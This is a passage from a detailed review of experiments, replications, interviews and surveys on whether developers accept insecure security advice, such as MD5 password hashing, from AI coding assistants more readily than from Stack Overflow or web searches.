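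For the chatbot-like tool, b was therefore about 0.15, since 6 of the 40 outcomes were secure. It ranged from 0 for the encryption key to 0.3 for command injection, and the 0.3 looks too high. One of the three people who avoided command injection never opened the tool for that task. Another kept the tool's risky setting and added a filter for two special characters. The researchers counted this as secure, but the printed code lets a semicolon through, which is enough to start a second command. The third rejected the tool's suggestion, but mainly because they doubted the code would work.

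Most people in this group only skimmed the code and checked that it ran. Four of the ten weren't confident they understood what they had submitted. The whole group still rated the command task "very easy".

### Why the completion tool did less damage

The lower acceptance rate for the completion tool doesn't show that its users were more careful. Most of them began by searching the web, and five of the ten pasted in code from websites. When someone pasted a complete snippet, the tool made no suggestion, so they had nothing to accept or reject. Others retyped code from a web page and tended to ignore suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write.

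Some people accepted bad suggestions while fixing an unrelated error. One security expert had chosen a secure encryption mode but, after getting an error about something else, accepted ECB when the tool offered it. The same person then accepted the fixed key to clear an error about key length. Acar's participants had used Stack Overflow in a similar way.

A planted suggestion measures b only among people who see it. We don't know how many users of the completion tool did, so 13 of 40 mixes rejection with lack of exposure. The chatbot-like tool comes closer to measuring b alone because most of its users relied on it instead of the web.

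In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly students, Oh and colleagues found that 51% often or always trusted code from completion tools, while only 12% said the same of tools that generate code from a description. In the laboratory, however, participants accepted far more of the insecure code from the less trusted type of tool. Although the survey and the experiment involved different people, stated trust was a poor guide to what code people accepted here.

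### Comparing the chatbot with the web

Oh and colleagues conclude that AI tools strongly influence the security of code. The experiment supports this in the sense that a tool that always gives bad advice produces bad code. It can't show whether developers are less critical of a chatbot than of a web page, because only the groups with AI tools got the planted advice, while the web-only group read whatever they found.

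What the participants found seems to explain much of their result. On the encryption task, four of them found the same page, whose example used a random key and a secure mode. On the command task, eight didn't think about the relevant setting but still wrote secure code because its default is safe.

On the database task, though, nine of the ten people in the web-only group wrote code open to SQL injection, as many as with the chatbot-like tool. One participant who wrote a secure query said they had done so by accident while removing errors. So developers using the web can be just as uncritical when the advice is bad, or when they already have a bad habit. The paper doesn't report what advice they read on this task, so we can't tell which it was.

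The web-only group was also the most confident that it understood its code on the database and command tasks. This doesn't fit the suggestion from Perry's experiment that AI makes people overconfident. Familiarity is a more likely explanation here, because most participants worked with databases regularly.

Security expertise gave little protection. Four people in each group worked mainly in cybersecurity, and none of the eight experts who had a tool used a secure encryption key. With the chatbot-like tool, experts accepted 11 of 16 insecure suggestions and the others accepted 22 of 24. With the completion tool, experts accepted a larger share than the others, 9 of 16 compared with 4 of 24. The non-experts had relied more on web examples, and when their code was secure, it was usually because the example was secure.

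Most of the experts knew about the general dangers, and some suspected that the study was about security. They said they had focused on getting the program to work because time was short. This is a problem for any laboratory estimate of b, since an expert in a hurry with nothing at stake may submit code they wouldn't release. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have paid less attention to security because the tasks weren't part of their real work.

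The model was also wrong whenever a task touched on security, whereas a real assistant mixes good and bad advice. The errors a company would see, shown in the last column, depend on that mixture. If 37% of an assistant's advice is insecure, as in Lu's tests of GPT-5.5, and b is 0.15, bad advice would make about 31% of programs insecure. With only bad advice, as in this experiment, the figure is 85%. An assistant that is wrong every time may also make an attentive user suspicious by the third task, in which case the experiment would overestimate b for later tasks.

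### Bad password advice with a warning

*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) tested whether developers were better at resisting bad advice in the password-storage task when given security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, or password guidelines from NIST and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on web security. The study assigned 76 freelance developers to four conditions. In three of these, a ChatGPT-like assistant suggested an implementation with MD5.

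All three remedies made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those notified about insecure AI recommendations accepted a weak suggestion that they mistakenly thought was secure. Many of them were confident that it was.

The 32% is a rough figure. If the groups were equal, each had 19 people, and if only one group received the notification, 32% would be six people. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 13% to 57%. Still, carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the result, because these developers had a reason to doubt the suggestion and judged it secure anyway. Someone who believes that MD5 is suitable for passwords would presumably accept it from a Stack Overflow answer too.

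If so, a low b for an AI assistant may mostly reflect gaps in developers' knowledge of password storage, with little or no effect from the source. Testing this would require another group that finds the same MD5 code in a Stack Overflow thread. The thread would also need a matching warning, since a warning is itself security advice. Some Stack Overflow answers do include such warnings, but Chen's team found that many insecure answers lack one.

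### The same code with a human or an AI label

Label experiments approach the problem from the other side. Everyone judges the same code, and the researchers change only who supposedly wrote it.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a code change with a proposed revision that they could accept or reject. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labeled human or AI, and took into account whether the revision was correct.

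They then distinguished over-compliance (accepting an incorrect revision) from under-compliance (rejecting a correct one). Over-compliance corresponds to a low b and under-compliance to a low a, so this is close to measuring a and b separately, although participants judged correctness in general rather than security.

The label had no statistically significant effect on people's decisions, but they accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex (p < 0.05). The label didn't measurably change the effect of complexity either.

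The complexity result matters when comparing real sources. An assistant may produce a whole login module where a Stack Overflow answer has ten lines. If developers then miss more mistakes in the assistant's code, its length and complexity could be the reason, even if they trust both sources equally.

Separating the errors also matters because a label that makes people more suspicious can leave the overall result unchanged. If half of the advice is secure and an AI label lowers a by as much as it raises b, the changes cancel out, as in the example with Acar's Stack Overflow group. An experiment that counted only secure programs would then find that the label had no effect.

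### Reviewers at Microsoft

An even larger experiment also found no effect of an AI label. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. Each piece had a commit message, a short note describing the change, which stated whether the author had used AI. The page also showed the author's rank, either the most junior level or the much higher "principal". The researchers varied both at random.

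Reviewers rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the author's competence. The AI label had no detectable effect on any measure, including the number of comments they left. But reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it supposedly came from a junior engineer (p = 0.026 for security).

So information about an author can change how secure identical code looks, even to professionals. Stack Overflow shows authors' reputation points, which are similar to rank. A developer might react more strongly to a high reputation than to knowing that a person, not an AI, wrote the answer. Butler's experiment makes this plausible, but it didn't test reputation points.

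The label in this experiment also described a human author who had used AI. The human remained responsible for the code, so the situation differs from that of a developer who copies an answer from a chatbot.

### Why other studies found an effect

Earlier experiments found that people rate work lower when it has an AI label. Butler and colleagues describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Only 41% of Gai's reviewers had adopted it, whereas 98% of Butler's used it to generate code at least occasionally.

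A source effect is best treated as specific to the time and participants of the study that found it. In 2020, Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes less often when the supposed author was a machine. Rahman and colleagues point out that the association was small and that the "machine" was an automated repair tool from before modern language models. People who now use an AI assistant every day may well react differently to the same label.

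The effect of a label may also depend on what researchers measure. Tang and colleagues (2024) had 28 students repair code and told only some of them that it came from a language model. According to Rahman's summary, the disclosure increased some forms of checking and improved performance. A label could therefore change how people work on code without changing how they rate it. Copying a suggestion into one's own program is closer to Tang's repair task than to Butler's ratings from one to five.

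*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that developers in Tang's study were unreliable at recognising machine-written code when nobody told them its origin. Participants are therefore less likely to notice when researchers put a false label on code. Leaving the label off also doesn't give a clean baseline, since each participant may make a different guess about where the code came from.

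### Two AI-written patches, one called human

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports the label experiment closest to security advice. Participants saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with two possible fixes, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each vulnerability, they chose the fix they thought was better and explained why. The researchers then told them, falsely, that one fix came from a human and the other from AI, and let them choose again.

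The analysis covers 93 people, 79 of them master's students taking software security courses and 14 of them professionals. After participants chose a fix, it was labeled "human" in two rounds and "AI" in the other two, giving 186 decisions of each type. This balance matters because some people change their minds simply because they are asked twice. If that were the only cause, they would switch equally often whichever label their chosen fix received.

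People showed some tendency to switch to the fix labeled as human, and some admitted to this bias. Those who mentioned the fix's origin in their explanations were also more likely to switch. Most people, however, ignored the label.

All the fixes came from AI, so a difference in quality between human and AI code can't explain this tendency. However, the label was probably unusually noticeable, because it appeared on a new page after participants had made a decision and was followed by an invitation to reconsider. Some participants may have taken this as a hint that the origin ought to matter, and after the first round they all knew it would be revealed. But people often like to stand by a choice they have just explained in writing, which would make the bias look smaller.

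The experiment provides little evidence about appropriate reliance. The researchers had tested and reviewed all eight fixes to confirm that they removed the vulnerability without breaking the program, so participants who switched did not end up with less secure code. Testing whether a human label makes people accept bad advice would require some bad fixes.

The bias against AI in this experiment is the opposite of the worry behind the planted-advice studies, where developers accepted most of what an AI tool suggested. The same person can show both tendencies, because a reviewer comparing two finished fixes can prefer the human one without extra work, while a developer with a deadline and only one suggestion has to do more work to reject it.

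### What a non-significant label effect can hide

Whether Singh and Butler's results show that labels don't matter depends on how large an effect they could have missed.

Singh's experiment had about 190 people per label. If around half of them accepted an incorrect revision, the margin of error for the difference between the labels would be about 10 percentage points either way, and wider if only some participants saw an incorrect revision. A 10-point difference in b would matter in practice, because with an assistant that gives insecure advice 37% of the time, it would change the outcome for nearly four programs in every hundred.

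Butler and colleagues estimated the effect on perceived competence at −0.03 on their standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to +0.06. They argue that this rules out a penalty as large as Gai's 0.31 standard deviations. This is stronger evidence than a p-value alone, and it resembles an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter.

But the interval describes the average over all reviewers, including people who never noticed the label. If only a third noticed it, a penalty of 0.31 among them would average out to roughly 0.10 overall, which is inside the interval. Butler and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had seen the label. Some clearly had, because 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on AI-labelled code (12%) mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. Many others may have noticed the label without mentioning it.

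Iannone's experiment suggests that a more prominent label would solve this problem but create another, because the more researchers draw attention to the advice's origin, the more participants may wonder what reaction they want. Asking participants at the end whether they remember the label is a simpler fix, since it doesn't change the task.

Even a precise estimate of no label effect would apply only to code review. Reviewers are supposed to look for faults, so they may examine code closely whatever its label. Someone looking up how to store a password mostly wants code that works, so how carefully they check it could depend more on the source.

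### What a label leaves out

None of these label experiments labeled the code as coming from Stack Overflow or Google. Researchers could easily do this by showing everyone the same snippet and saying that it came from a chatbot, a Stack Overflow answer or a page found through Google. But that would test only what developers believe about the names.

A snippet shown with only the label "from Stack Overflow" lacks the votes, dates, comments and competing answers that surround it on the site. If developers treat the site's advice differently because they read the comments, an experiment that changes only the label will miss that difference and could find no effect, even if the difference is large on the real site.

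Researchers could add the missing cues by building an imitation thread, as Figl and colleagues did, but they would then have to decide what counts as the same advice. A comment saying that MD5 is unsafe is part of the content, but a date or a score of 145 is harder to classify, because it is part of the site's usual appearance and also gives the reader information about this particular answer. If the imitation thread has a high score and the chatbot answer has none, the two differ in more than origin.

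Small changes in presentation can affect what people do with identical code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers up to ten minutes to solve a JavaScript puzzle on their own. They then received an AI-written solution, with or without explanatory comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. The researchers told everyone that the solution came from AI.

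The presence of comments significantly affected how much of the solution people adopted, whatever their expertise. Li and colleagues had expected comments to help people understand the code and so encourage them to use it. The code's function and label were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference.

They measured uptake by the similarity between the AI's solution and the code each person finally submitted. This is more objective than asking people whether they would use the code, though two people can also write similar solutions independently. Overall similarity would be too crude for security advice, because a developer can copy forty lines of a login function and change only the call to MD5, or keep that call and rewrite everything else.

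Code comments complicate comparisons between AI assistants and Stack Overflow. If an assistant explains its code line by line and a Stack Overflow answer doesn't, developers may adopt the assistant's code more readily because of the explanations. An experimenter who leaves the comments as they are therefore can't attribute the result to the code's origin alone. Giving both sources the same comments solves this problem, but it also removes a difference that developers would meet in real use.

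Conversation is even harder to hold constant, because a chatbot responds to objections, whereas a Q&A thread stays the same when a developer rereads it. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, one participant kept asking the manipulated tool for more secure code and improved on some of its insecure suggestions. From then on, this participant was no longer working with the advice the researchers had planted. The researchers could have prevented this by making the tool repeat its first answer, but it would then have behaved less like a chatbot.

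## Password-storage studies repeated after AI assistants arrived

Researchers can also study the effect of AI assistants by repeating an experiment that predates them. They keep the old task and scoring, recruit new participants, and compare the results. They don't have to assign a source, because many developers have since switched sources on their own. Researchers can therefore observe real habits, which a rule such as "use only Stack Overflow" would suppress. But everything else that changed between the two dates also affects the comparison, including who takes part.

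Password storage is a good test case because Naiakshina and colleagues set the task in 2017, and members of the team repeated it several times before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Students and freelancers before ChatGPT

Participants in these studies write the registration code for an unfinished Java application, and about half of them receive a security instruction. In 2017, none of the ten students without that instruction stored the passwords securely.

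*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. Eighteen of them came from the original sample, so this was not an independent replication. Of the 20 students given a security instruction, 12 hashed the passwords, and nine of those reached a security score of six. None of the other 20 submitted hashed passwords. Only two had tried, and one of them got hashing to work but accidentally deleted part of the code and left hashing out of the final version.

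The framework also mattered. Half of the students used Spring, which has a ready-made function for hashing passwords, and half used JSF, which doesn't. All seven Spring users who hashed the passwords scored six, compared with two of the five JSF users who did.

Of the 28 students who didn't store the passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 people through Freelancer.com for €100 or €200 each. If someone delivered code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers usually asked for secure storage afterwards.

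Believing that the job was real did not make the freelancers much more careful. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 given a security instruction hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 22 not given one. The difference was significant (p = 0.03 after correction, excluding one person who suspected it was a study).

Hashing is also a weak standard for secure storage. Five of those 13 used bare MD5, and only five reached a score of six. Other freelancers used Base64, which only rewrites data in a different set of characters, so anyone can reverse it. When the company asked one freelancer to store the passwords securely, he called it "a piece of cake" and added MD5 without a salt within ten minutes.

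*Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the task with freelancers but told them it was research. Of the 22 people given a security instruction, 15 submitted secure code, as did 5 of the 21 without one. Danilova and colleagues concluded that deceiving the earlier freelancers had not had a large effect. This makes the later comparison easier, because the freelancers in 2024 also knew they were in a study.

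### Copying from the web

Of the 40 students in the 2018 study, 17 copied code for storing passwords from websites, and 12 of them hashed the passwords in their final submissions. None of the other 23 hashed them. Five of the students who copied code did not submit a secure solution, though some summaries reverse the finding and say that everyone who copied code did.

This result compares students who copied code with students who did not, so it does not directly contradict Acar's finding that developers restricted to Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those restricted to official documentation. The students who copied password code also seem to have been nearly the same people as those who tried to secure the passwords at all. Seventeen copied and 16 tried, and 14 in each group had received the security instruction. Nobody succeeded without copying, but the comparison does not show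 that copying itself makes code more secure.

The students also found better advice than Acar's participants had. Naiakshina and colleagues scored the examples on the pages the students had copied from, on the same scale as the submissions. The nine students who scored six had all copied from pages that used up-to-date methods. No student copied the worst example on a page.

The security instruction may have helped them find these pages. Someone told to store passwords securely will probably search for how to do it, whereas Acar's participants rarely mentioned security in their searches. In the formula, the instruction can raise s, the secure share of the advice people find, as well as a, the chance that they write secure code after finding secure advice.

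Copying still sometimes led to mistakes. One student copied a setting of 1,000 rounds from a 2013 tutorial. Another merged code from four websites and ended up without a salt, because the Stack Overflow answer took the salt as an input and didn't show how to generate one.

### The same task in 2023 and 2024

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task twice in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*. The first study ran in a German laboratory between August and November 2023 with 21 computer science students. The second ran online from February to June 2024 with 80 freelancers from Upwork. Both studies used JSF and the original code.

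The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One was told to use any AI tool they liked, one received a security instruction, one received both instructions, and one received neither. Everyone could use any source on the internet, so people without the AI instruction could still use AI. The experiment therefore measures the effect of telling people to use AI, not of giving them access to it.

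Yardim and colleagues also kept the seven-point security score from 2017, which makes the results comparable across years but preserves the score's weaknesses. A single round of SHA-256 with a random salt earns five points, only one fewer than bcrypt, although an attacker can test password guesses against it far faster. None of the 80 freelancers used Argon2.

Only eight of the 21 students got their code to work. Seven of those eight hashed the passwords, so the main obstacle was getting the application to run. Of the ten students with the AI instruction, seven submitted functional solutions and six hashed the passwords. Of the 11 without it, only one submitted a functional solution, and that student also hashed the passwords. Screen recordings show that seven of those 11 used an assistant too, so the results don't compare using AI with working without it.

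Some of these students weren't sure they were allowed to use AI. One opened ChatGPT on a personal tablet, and another avoided AI because using it seemed to go against the purpose of the study. The group with only the security instruction also had less experience with the task's software, averaging 8.8 on a scale from 4 to 28, compared with 13.8 for the group with both instructions. With five or six people per group, such differences could explain much of the result.

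### What the screen recordings show

All seven students who hashed the passwords had copied the code, as in the earlier studies, but the sources had changed. The students in 2017 had mostly copied from blog posts. In 2023, four copied from ChatGPT, one from Microsoft Copilot (a chatbot that also links to web pages), one from a blog post and one from a Stack Overflow thread.

The recordings also show that developers can receive secure advice and not use it. One student, who had the AI instruction but not the security instruction, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. The answer mentioned bcrypt among suggestions for making the code work, and the student adopted every suggestion except that one. Yardim and colleagues think the student deliberately left it out, but the student said in the interview that they had been unaware of security, so they may have skimmed past it instead.

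Two other students, both given the security instruction, started with a recommendation for bcrypt but ended up with something weaker. Screen recordings suggest that they had trouble importing the bcrypt library, and they then asked ChatGPT for a way to hash passwords without adding a library. ChatGPT gave both of them a single round of SHA-256. The salted version earned five points and the unsalted one earned two.

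ChatGPT gave another student in the same study a better answer, PBKDF2, which is included in Java's own library. These two cases show that a developer who can't get a secure solution to work can ask an assistant for an easier one, and the assistant may provide it without making clear what the developer is giving up. A Stack Overflow thread doesn't pose this risk in the same form.

The highest-scoring student had no security instruction but already knew about hashing and salting, and came across Argon2 in Microsoft Copilot, on Stack Overflow and on OWASP's password-storage page. OWASP recommended Argon2 but offered no code, so the student looked at a Stack Overflow thread and then asked Copilot for a Java example. Links in Copilot's answer helped the student install the library. The student's solution earned all seven points, which nobody had achieved in the earlier studies.

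The student's prior knowledge and OWASP's advice probably influenced the choice of Argon2 more than Copilot did. If the researchers had recorded only where the final code came from, they would have credited Copilot alone. A new experiment would therefore benefit from recording where participants first learned of a method as well as where they copied the code.

### The effect of the security instruction

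The freelancers provide much stronger evidence, because there were 20 in each condition and all but two submitted functional solutions. The table shows their first submissions, with means from the paper's table of group scores and counts from its list of individual results.

| Instruction | Mean security score | Hashed the passwords | Scored at least six | Reported using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
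| None | 1.3 | 4 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 7 of 20 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 2 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 15 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

(A passage in the paper gives 4.6 and 3.9 as the first-submission scores for the last two groups, but those are their final scores.)

The security instruction raised the mean by 2.7 points among people without the AI instruction (corrected p = 0.006) and by 3.0 points among those with it (corrected p = 0.002). The average effect was about 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 3.9. The researchers assigned the instruction at random, so differences in skill or motivation are unlikely to explain the effect. The studies from 2018, 2019 and 2020 had also found a large effect.

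Revisions made after the first submission support this result. Yardim and colleagues asked everyone who had stored plain-text passwords to revise their code to store them securely. Thirty-two of these people had received no security instruction at the start, and half of them reached six points after this one request. That half evidently could store passwords securely with whatever sources they had, but hadn't done so until asked.

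The instruction did not work for everyone. Six freelancers declined the chance to resubmit after the request, and several of them believed their passwords were already safe. Some had used Base64 and thought it was encryption, a mistake freelancers also made in 2019. Similarly, in the previous section's experiment with a manipulated ChatGPT, some developers accepted weak advice because they thought it was secure.

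### Did using AI make the passwords more secure?

Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI use strengthened the effect of the security instruction. Their evidence comes from comparing freelancers who said they had used AI with those who said they hadn't. These are the mean scores for first submissions:

| Instruction | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Use AI | 0.43 | 0 |
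| Store passwords securely | 4.18 | 3.72 |
| Both | 4.62 | 0.86 |

The conclusion depends mainly on the last row, where the difference was significant (p = 0.014). But participants decided for themselves whether to use AI, so the users and non-users may have differed in other ways. The seven non-users in that row had all failed to follow an instruction to use AI. Six of them also submitted plain-text passwords, despite the security instruction. They may simply have read the task carelessly.

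Yardim and colleagues point out that three of these six believed their submissions were secure, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. An assistant might have corrected them. But the non-users in the third row, who also had the security instruction, averaged 3.72. Neither group used AI, so AI use can't explain the gap between 3.72 and 0.86, which is far larger than the 0.46 gap between users and non-users in the third row.

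The randomised comparison doesn't support the claim either. If using AI made passwords more secure, the groups with the AI instruction should have scored higher, because more of their members used AI. They scored lower, by 1.0 point without the security instruction and 0.7 points with it, though neither difference was significant. The average effect was −0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.8 to +0.2, so the AI instruction probably didn't help much and may have done some harm.

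This is still a weak test of the effect of using AI, because the AI instruction raised reported use by only 25 percentage points, from 18 of 40 people to 28 of 40. If the instruction affected scores only through that increase, the effect of using AI would be four times the effect of the instruction, or −3.2 points. The margin of error is about four points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a modest benefit to a very large harm. The instruction could also have affected scores by suggesting that the researchers cared about AI use and not about security.

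One pattern in AI's favour is that AI users had higher average scores than non-users in all four groups after the requests for secure storage. In the group with only the AI instruction, AI users averaged 4.1 and non-users 1.2 (p = 0.035). An assistant may well help once a developer wants a secure solution and asks for one. But this comparison has the same problem as the earlier one, because the five non-users in that group had also ignored the AI instruction.

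AI seems to have made little difference among participants who were given no security instruction. In their first submissions, 3 of the 20 AI users with functional solutions hashed the passwords, compared with 3 of the 18 non-users. In the Gemini experiment, by contrast, 81% of the functional solutions written with AI stored passwords securely. The researchers had asked everyone to pay attention to security, which could account for much of the difference, although the two experiments also used different assistants.

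It also casts doubt on the idea that assistants protect developers who never think about password storage. The assistants these freelancers used seem to have often suggested either plain text or a secure method that the developer dropped. Without recordings of the freelancers' chats, it is impossible to tell which happened more often. Coding agents that write and edit the whole program have since become common and might give a different result.

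### Comparing the freelancers across years

Yardim and colleagues also compared their freelancers with those from 2019. Scores had risen both with and without a security instruction, which the researchers took as a sign that AI had helped. For a closer match, the table leaves out the 2024 groups with the AI instruction. "Secure" means the person at least hashed the passwords.

| Freelancers | Secure, with a security instruction | Mean score | Secure, without one | Mean score |
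|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, believed the job was real | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2.2 | 4 of 22 (18%) | 0.8 |
| 2020, knew it was research | 15 of 22 (68%) | – | 5 of 21 (24%) | – |
| 2024, knew it was research | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4.0 | 4 of 19 (21%) | 1.3 |

Among developers who were given no security instruction, the share who hashed the passwords barely changed in five years. AI assistants did not lead more of them to think of security on their own.

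With the instruction, the mean score rose from 2.2 in 2019 to 4.0 in 2024, partly because people chose better methods. Five of the 13 who hashed the passwords in 2019 used bare MD5, compared with none of the 16 in 2024, most of whom used bcrypt. AI could have contributed to the rise, but it can't explain most of it, because the nine people in 2024 who said they hadn't used AI still averaged 3.7, which is 1.5 points above the 2019 mean.

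That calculation assumes that people reported their AI use correctly. The student study gives some reason to doubt this, since one student said they had used no AI during the task but the recording showed them using Microsoft Copilot. The calculation also assumes that the non-users were typical. Developers who already know how to store passwords may have less need for an assistant, so the non-users' scores could overstate how well the AI users would have done without one.

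Recruitment had also changed. The 2019 freelancers came from Freelancer.com and thought they were working for a start-up, while those in 2024 came from Upwork and had applied to take part in research. Danilova and colleagues had found that openly announcing a study made little difference, so the framing is a less likely cause. But the two platforms may attract developers with different skills. Tutorials and libraries may also have improved over those five years, which would help people who searched the web without AI.

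Comparing the security instruction's effect in 2019 and 2024 would cancel out any change that raised both groups' scores equally, such as a more skilled sample. The instruction raised scores by about 1.4 points in 2019 and 2.7 in 2024. The difference of 1.3 has a margin of error of about two points either way, so there is no firm evidence that the instruction became more effective. Even if it did, better web pages could have produced the same change, because they help only people who look for secure methods.

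The student studies show that comparisons across years can mislead. Of the 20 students who used JSF in the 2018 study, 11 got the application to work. In 2023 only 8 of 21 did, although most of them used AI. This drop is poor evidence that AI made students worse at programming, because the task reused the old setup, many students struggled with its server and database, and the 2023 students reported slightly less experience with the tools than the students in 2017.

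Repeating the old task would give clearer evidence if researchers also randomly assigned some new participants to work without AI. Both groups would then come from the same platform and year and have access to the same web pages. Researchers could still use the earlier studies to check whether developers' habits had changed, but they would no longer need those studies to estimate AI's effect.

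## What developers say and report about their sources

Interviews, forum posts and surveys show how far developers have moved from Stack Overflow and Google to AI assistants, and the reasons they give. Developers also report how carefully they check AI suggestions, which we can compare with their behavior in experiments.

### Interviews with experienced professionals

Klemmer and colleagues held their 27 interviews between July 2023 and March 2024, so the participants were describing early versions of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Participants had to use AI assistants and deal with security at least sometimes. They had worked in the software industry for an average of 14.6 years, and eight were security experts. They rated their secure-coding skills much higher than freelancers and students had in earlier research, so they were probably more careful or more confident than most developers.

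Many of them used assistants for security work, most often to find and fix vulnerabilities in code. One used ChatGPT for threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) and said it sometimes suggested attacks they would have forgotten. Another tried this, found the result "a nightmare" and did the job by hand. The security specialists used assistants for such tasks slightly less than the software engineers did.

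Almost all the participants also generated code with assistants, and were most likely to receive security advice they hadn't asked for when doing so. One participant complained that the assistant didn't write code to hash or salt passwords unless told to.

Most participants distrusted the assistants' suggestions, usually because they had seen code that didn't work, outdated answers and invented facts, rather than because they had experienced a security problem. They reasoned that a tool that gets ordinary code wrong probably gets security wrong too. Some complained that assistants sound just as confident when they are wrong, and many said that wrong suggestions are hard to recognise. Only a few had found actual security flaws in AI-generated code, but such flaws may still have been common, since developers can't report the ones they miss.

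The developers generally checked suggested code in three steps. Almost all said they read the code first, but most were looking for mistakes in how it worked, and one said they didn't check security at all. Many then copied the code, ran it, and fixed whatever failed. About half also had colleagues review the code before it went into the shared project, and many used software tests. A few never copied the code and instead wrote their own version after reading the suggestion.

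The first two steps would do little to catch a password stored as a bare MD5 hash, because the login would still work. The third might catch it if the reviewer knows about password storage. Some participants said that AI-generated code went through exactly the same review as code written by people, and one compared using it to copying from Stack Overflow, where the developer is also responsible for the result. This suggests that the source of code doesn't affect how it is reviewed. But a company's review rules are weak evidence of how closely a developer reads a suggestion before pasting it in.

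Several participants thought that short suggestions were safer. One said that the small functions he generated had no security concerns at all. He may be partly right, since the reviewers in Singh's experiment accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. But even one line can make code insecure, for example by hashing passwords with MD5 instead of bcrypt.

Klemmer and colleagues also searched five Reddit forums to see whether a wider group shared these views. They found 68 relevant posts and 122 comments. Only two of the posts and none of the comments were specifically about security, although 24 comments warned that AI-generated code is often poor and shouldn't be relied on. The interviewees raised plenty of security concerns, but they were being asked about security. Developers writing unprompted hardly mentioned it, which is probably closer to how they think when they look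 up how to build a login page.

### Interviews followed by a coding task

*From Preventive to Reactive* (May 2026) can compare what developers said with what the same people did a few minutes later. The researchers recruited 15 professionals between November 2025 and January 2026, all with one to five years' experience, and interviewed them about security and AI assistants. Fourteen then worked on a programming task with a coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could choose to add a function for updating user profiles, set up a new server project, or fix a bug that mixed up users' uploaded files. The task descriptions didn't mention security.

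In the interviews, most participants rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and most said they didn't fully trust it with security-sensitive code. Several described the assistant as a junior colleague whose work needs checking. In the coding sessions, none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt by the paper's main count, though another passage gives the number as 12.

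Only two participants noticed security problems not mentioned in the task. One saw that the profile function took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a type of attack he hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

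The paper's main finding is that AI assistants shift security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, where developers are under time pressure and apply it less consistently. This fits what the participants said, and in the sessions their stated concern about security often didn't lead to action. The study can't show that AI caused this, because it had no group working without AI and developers also left security out before assistants existed, as many students did in the 2017 password study.

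The result is more striking because the participants had just talked about security in an interview. However, one said that he was satisfied with his code for the study but wouldn't have been at work.

The researchers also report that it made no difference whether people had started their careers before or after AI assistants became common. With only two successes among 14 people, the study couldn't have detected a difference. The grouping is also questionable, since two developers classed as having started before 2022 reported only two years' experience.

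### Where developers look for help in 2026

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published in October, 83% of respondents said they look for answers by searching online and 70% by asking an AI agent, so at least 53% do both. Some of those who search online may read only Google's AI-written summary, so we don't know how many read pages written by people.

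About 64% said they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16% said they visit it more to check where an AI answer came from. Replying to critics, the company's head of community added that developers report asking more advanced questions there (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). Most developers probably see password storage as a simple question, so it is likely among those they now ask AI assistants instead.

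The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The 2026 figure isn't directly comparable, because the survey question is now about which kinds of AI tools people use at work.

All these percentages come from volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so the site's regular users are more likely to take part. Developers who have stopped visiting the site are probably underrepresented, and the survey may therefore understate the move away from it.

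The number of new questions on Stack Overflow doesn't depend on who answers a survey. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives monthly totals from a public copy of the site's database. The total peaked at 207,169 in March 2014, then fell to 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and to 969 in September 2026. It had almost halved before ChatGPT, a decline many developers blame on the site's unfriendliness to beginners, and has since fallen by another 99%.

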